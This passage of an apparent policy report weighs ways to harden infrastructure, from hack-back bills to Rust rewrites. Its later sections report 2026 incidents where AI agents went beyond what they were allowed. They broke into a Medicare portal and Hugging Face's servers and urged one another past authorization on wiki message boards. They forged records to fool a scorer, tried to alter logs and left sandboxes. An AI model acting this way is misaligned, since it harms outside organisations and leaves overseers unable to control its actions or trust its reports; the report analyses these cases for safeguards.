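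Floodlight would let strangers test a system but not repair it. Rapoza and BrickerBot's author openly argued for changing other people's machines without their consent, but none of the plans in the table would let an AI do that. Floodlight ends in a warning, and about 60% of the operators warned about Heartbleed had still not patched a week or so later, so someone could revive the argument for patching without consent. But an AI working from outside would have to install a patch on equipment it had never seen, without knowing what else was connected to it. Even agents with a program's full source code and tests write many wrong patches.

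### Letting companies hack back

Some members of Congress have proposed letting companies enter other people's computers to stop attacks. Representative Tom Graves introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017 and again in 2019. It would have let a company under attack enter the attacker's computer to identify the attacker, interrupt the attack or monitor the attacker. The company would have had to notify the FBI first, and could not have destroyed data belonging to anyone else. The bill offered a defence against prosecution but not against lawsuits, and Congress never passed it.

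In August 2025 Representative David Schweikert proposed a bill that would let the president issue letters of marque to people who pursue foreign cybercriminals. Governments once gave these licences to private ships so that they could seize enemy vessels.

Supporters reasonably complain that the FBI can't respond to every intrusion, and that a company watching an attack may have information that will be useless by the time an agent calls back.

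But attackers often work through machines that belong to someone else. A power company that traced Volt Typhoon's traffic would have found an old router in somebody's home or office. If the company broke into the router and made a mistake, an innocent owner would lose their connection. If the machine was abroad, the foreign government might not care whether the intruder was a company or the American state, particularly if the president had signed the licence. A dishonest company could also claim to be under attack to justify looking around a competitor's network.

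Hacking back could make infrastructure less secure. A company that breaks into computers needs working exploits, and an exploit stops working on machines that get the patch. The company therefore has a reason not to tell the software's maker about the flaws it uses. If a hospital's system has the same flaw, the hospital stays vulnerable while the company keeps it secret. Interrupting an attack also doesn't fix the flaw that let the attacker in.

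Companies have a slower alternative. Since 2010 Microsoft has repeatedly gone to court for permission to seize the internet addresses that criminals use to control botnets. A judge sees the evidence first, and nobody has to enter a victim's machine.

### Rewriting the code instead

Every plan above deals with flaws one at a time, and each stronger AI model can find more of them in the same code. The alternative is to rewrite software so that whole classes of flaw become impossible.

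Memory errors are the best candidates. Programs written in C and C++ can read or write outside the memory set aside for a task, and an attacker can often use this to take control. Microsoft reported in 2019 that about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year were memory errors. Rust, a newer language, checks how a program uses memory before it is built and rejects most programs that could make these errors.

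IFP published The Great Refactor, a companion to Patchlight that would use AI to translate important open-source code into Rust. Its proposed budget is about $100 million, and its goal is to secure 100 million lines of code by 2030. DARPA has funded research on automatic translation from C to Rust since 2024. Brundage thinks Patchlight could keep out less skilled attackers, but that keeping out the best ones would require combining it with plans like The Great Refactor.

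The strongest evidence for safer languages comes from Google's Android, where memory errors fell from 76% of vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Google achieved this mostly by writing new code in safer languages and leaving the old code alone. This worked because memory errors were concentrated in new code, which fits with Ozment and Schechter's finding that old code slowly runs out of flaws.

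The case for translating old code is stronger now that AI has become good at finding flaws that people missed for decades. It is better for infrastructure than for phones because a utility can't wait for the maker of its old software to write new features.

A Rust translation of a program has to behave exactly like the original, including in ways that nobody documented. AI agents already change a program's behaviour by accident when they patch a few lines, and a translation rewrites every line. Google DeepMind has tried a less drastic approach, using CodeMender to add annotations to parts of an existing C library that make the compiler insert memory checks. This removes fewer kinds of error than Rust does, but maintainers who have never used Rust can still read the result.

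Rust also wouldn't have protected the fictional town. The town's message library accepted a command without checking who had sent it, and a perfect translation into Rust would do the same.

Mathematical verification could catch that flaw if somebody wrote down that every command needs a check. DARPA tested the approach on an unmanned helicopter in the 2010s. Engineers rebuilt its most important software with proofs, then gave professional hackers control of a less important part of its computer. The hackers couldn't reach the flight controls from there.

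The proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. The original proof of seL4, a small operating system core used in that project, took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. AI should greatly reduce that work, but people still have to decide what the software is supposed to do. For a 30-year-old control program, that may mean asking engineers who have retired.

The people recommending these methods often sell them. Galois, which took part in the helicopter project, sells such proofs, and AI companies would sell the model use needed for a huge translation. There is still good reason to take the approach seriously, because IFP sells neither proofs nor model use, and the Android results don't depend on sellers' claims.

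Most makers of industrial software have little reason to pay for a rewrite, because their customers bear most of the cost of an attack. To change that, Moussouris suggests that governments consider making software companies liable for their products' flaws, and require them to spend a share of their profits on maintaining the open-source libraries they use.

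## AI agents that broke into real systems, 2026

Any plan to have AI agents test infrastructure depends on the agents attacking only the systems they have permission to attack. In 2026, agents made by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into systems without authorization. None of these agents was trying to harden anything, but their behaviour is the best evidence so far of how capable agents can exceed their permissions.

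### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Portal, an Australian government website with data on the country's public health insurance. The agent had been working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent accessed both public and non-public files.

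The Australian government learned of the breach only in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, 2026, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). Emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also show delays and worries in Canberra.

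This agent's job had nothing to do with hacking, so a rule that limited only attacking agents would not have covered it. A hardening programme would probably also use agents for routine work such as collecting manuals or cataloguing pumps, and those agents would need limits too.

### Hugging Face

On July 16, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its production network. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company had told the police but did not know whose model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the break-in.

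OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the most its models could do, and had not given them direct access to the internet. The models got access anyway and looked for solutions on other companies' systems. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this.

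OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. They obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform, and copied private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets that its users download, but had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace credentials. OpenAI (2026) added in an update that the agents also used four accounts on four other services.

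The agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on July 11. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and published its account before OpenAI had noticed the intrusion. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about activity in its own network, and the next day OpenAI connected that activity to Hugging Face. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet. But the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this behavior was, so they repaired the affected server and let the tests resume.

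OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It locked away the research model, delayed some training runs and tightened its test environments.

Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, does not think the agents went rogue. He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, that the agent did what OpenAI had asked and that "its way out of it was to cheat". That description seems fair, but it should not reassure a utility, because it means that an agent can break into a system without any hostile aim. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, pointed out that the immediate consequences were limited but could have been much worse in a hospital or a power grid.

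The attack led to some hardening. Hugging Face fixed the flaws that the agents had used, and OpenAI reported others to the maker of a program in its test environment. OpenAI treated the incident as another reason to give security teams such models. The incident supports the company's claim that the models can find new flaws in a real system without seeing the source code. But an authorized test might have found the same flaws without exposing private data or involving the police.

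### Cases that came out later

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the cases Anthropic disclosed in July also began in a test, and that Claude attacked three outside organisations in them.

OpenAI's list of incidents is longer, and outsiders found some of them. In early September, Reuters reported that a swarm of the company's agents had taken over a communally edited German website and used it to cheat during tests. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had been using wikis as message boards. Satter, who wrote the Reuters story, also reported that company officials had known about the German site for weeks without disclosing it. A few days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, had found more websites where agents apparently built by OpenAI had acted without authorization.

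That month OpenAI began publishing such incidents under a new disclosure framework, starting with six, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). In early October, chief executive Sam Altman said that more would follow but none as severe as those already public, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models* (Constantin, 2026). Ten days later the company published four more, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical", although it had taken months to discover or disclose them, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). By then it had published 19 cases, most from May or June.

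These are only the cases that somebody noticed and made public, and nobody has published how many tasks the agents completed within their permitted scope. We therefore can't work out from these cases how often agents go outside it.

### What agents do when they are stuck

OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorized message board during the incident.

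A hardening programme would deliberately give agents impossible tasks. If a utility asks an AI to break into its control system and the AI can find no flaw, it should report that it failed. This should happen more often the better the programme works. An agent that has learned to keep going until it gets in may instead try to get in through the systems of a supplier or a neighbouring town. Developers could reduce this risk by rewarding a well-documented failure as highly as a break-in.

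Telling agents which targets are allowed may not be enough. One agent noted in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and then that its goal was still to find a solution. Another paused because it recognised that it should not harm real systems, but a third told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. OpenAI uses this exchange to show how agents could push each other into behaviour that nobody intended.

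The number of agents made the problem worse. OpenAI had meant them to work separately, but about 1,200 used the message board in a week, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. A programme that tested many utilities at once would have to keep its agents from sharing targets and passwords. Otherwise, one agent's mistake could spread as an error in a benevolent worm does.

### Would a supervised tester behave better?

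An agent built for authorized tests would probably cause fewer problems. OpenAI had left its usual safeguards off, and its agents worked for days before anyone intervened. A utility could give an agent a short list of targets, block its access to everything else and have a person watch it. Human testers also stray from their targets, as the gas utility's consultants did.

A hardening programme would find some of OpenAI's circumstances hard to avoid, though. A model that refuses to hack is useless as a tester, so the programme, like OpenAI, has to switch off some safeguards. One of OpenAI's main remedies, isolating its test environments more thoroughly, works for a copy of a control system, but on a live network the agent has to be able to reach the equipment it is testing.

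The most useful measurements come from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. The company put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports these rates:

| Model | Share of scenarios in which it went outside |
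|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2's rate is less than a tenth of Mythos 5's. This suggests that developers can do a lot to keep agents within their limits, and that the choice of model matters greatly.

But even 3.1% is high for a large programme. Suppose a programme tests 50 utilities, each test gives the agent one comparable opportunity to stray, and the results are independent. The chance that the agent strays at least once is 1 − 0.969^50, or about 79%. With Mythos 5, at least one such incident would be practically certain.

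That estimate may be too pessimistic, because Anthropic made the sandbox weak on purpose and a real programme should have better barriers. An agent that leaves the sandbox may also do no harm, for example if it only opens a file. But Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. Nobody seems to have published a comparable rate for human testers, so we can't say whether 3.1% is better or worse than what utilities already accept.

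### Whose record to believe

After a test, the owner needs to know what the agent entered and changed, but the agent's own report may not be reliable. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risks, examined about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that more than 7% of them contained false records that agents had created deliberately.

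The false records the investigators saw were easy to spot and seemed aimed more at fooling an automatic scorer than at deceiving people. Agents also tried to change the original logs, but the investigators saw no sign that any agent had succeeded. OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, which covered only a week of activity and did not assess the company's safeguards.

A utility should therefore keep its own record of a test where the agent can't reach it. Hugging Face could reconstruct the attack in hours because it had logged more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. A small water utility may have no such log, so a programme would need to set one up before testing.

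Hugging Face first tried to read its log with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so it ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead. It advises other defenders to have a capable model ready before an emergency, but few small utilities could run one without help.

### Who is liable

A developer whose agent breaks into someone else's system may not have committed a crime. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert and hacker, told Straight Arrow for *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the law on AI hacking is still unclear, because hacking is a crime only if a person does it knowingly. OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face.

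The managers of a hardening programme would have a weaker version of this defence, because they would have told the agent to break into something, even if it then broke into the wrong system. The system's owner could also sue for negligence, which depends on whether the managers took reasonable care, not on whether they intended the break-in. OpenAI has publicly warned that agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed", so the next company to lose control of one will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

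Regulators can act without waiting for a victim to sue. The European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October, after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the requests. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January, and fines could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. Stanciuc notes that the Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

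The EU's AI Act exempts research, and Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the companies' testing. Bloomberg's sources disagree, saying the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

Both sides can cite the Act's wording, which exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". OpenAI had planned an isolated test, but its agents attacked a real company during it. The exemption also seems to fit OpenAI's internal research model better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

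A European hardening programme could hardly rely on the exemption if it sent agents into a working power plant, since that would be a test in real conditions from the start. Even under a broad reading, the programme would still have to comply with national laws against unauthorized access.

A contract can settle in advance who pays if an agent damages the utility that invited it. It can also require the testing company to report any intrusion outside the agreed targets within a day. Under such a rule, Australia would not have waited about three months to be told. But a neighbouring town whose pumps the agent stopped by mistake would not be a party to the contract, so the programme would need insurance or a public fund to compensate it.
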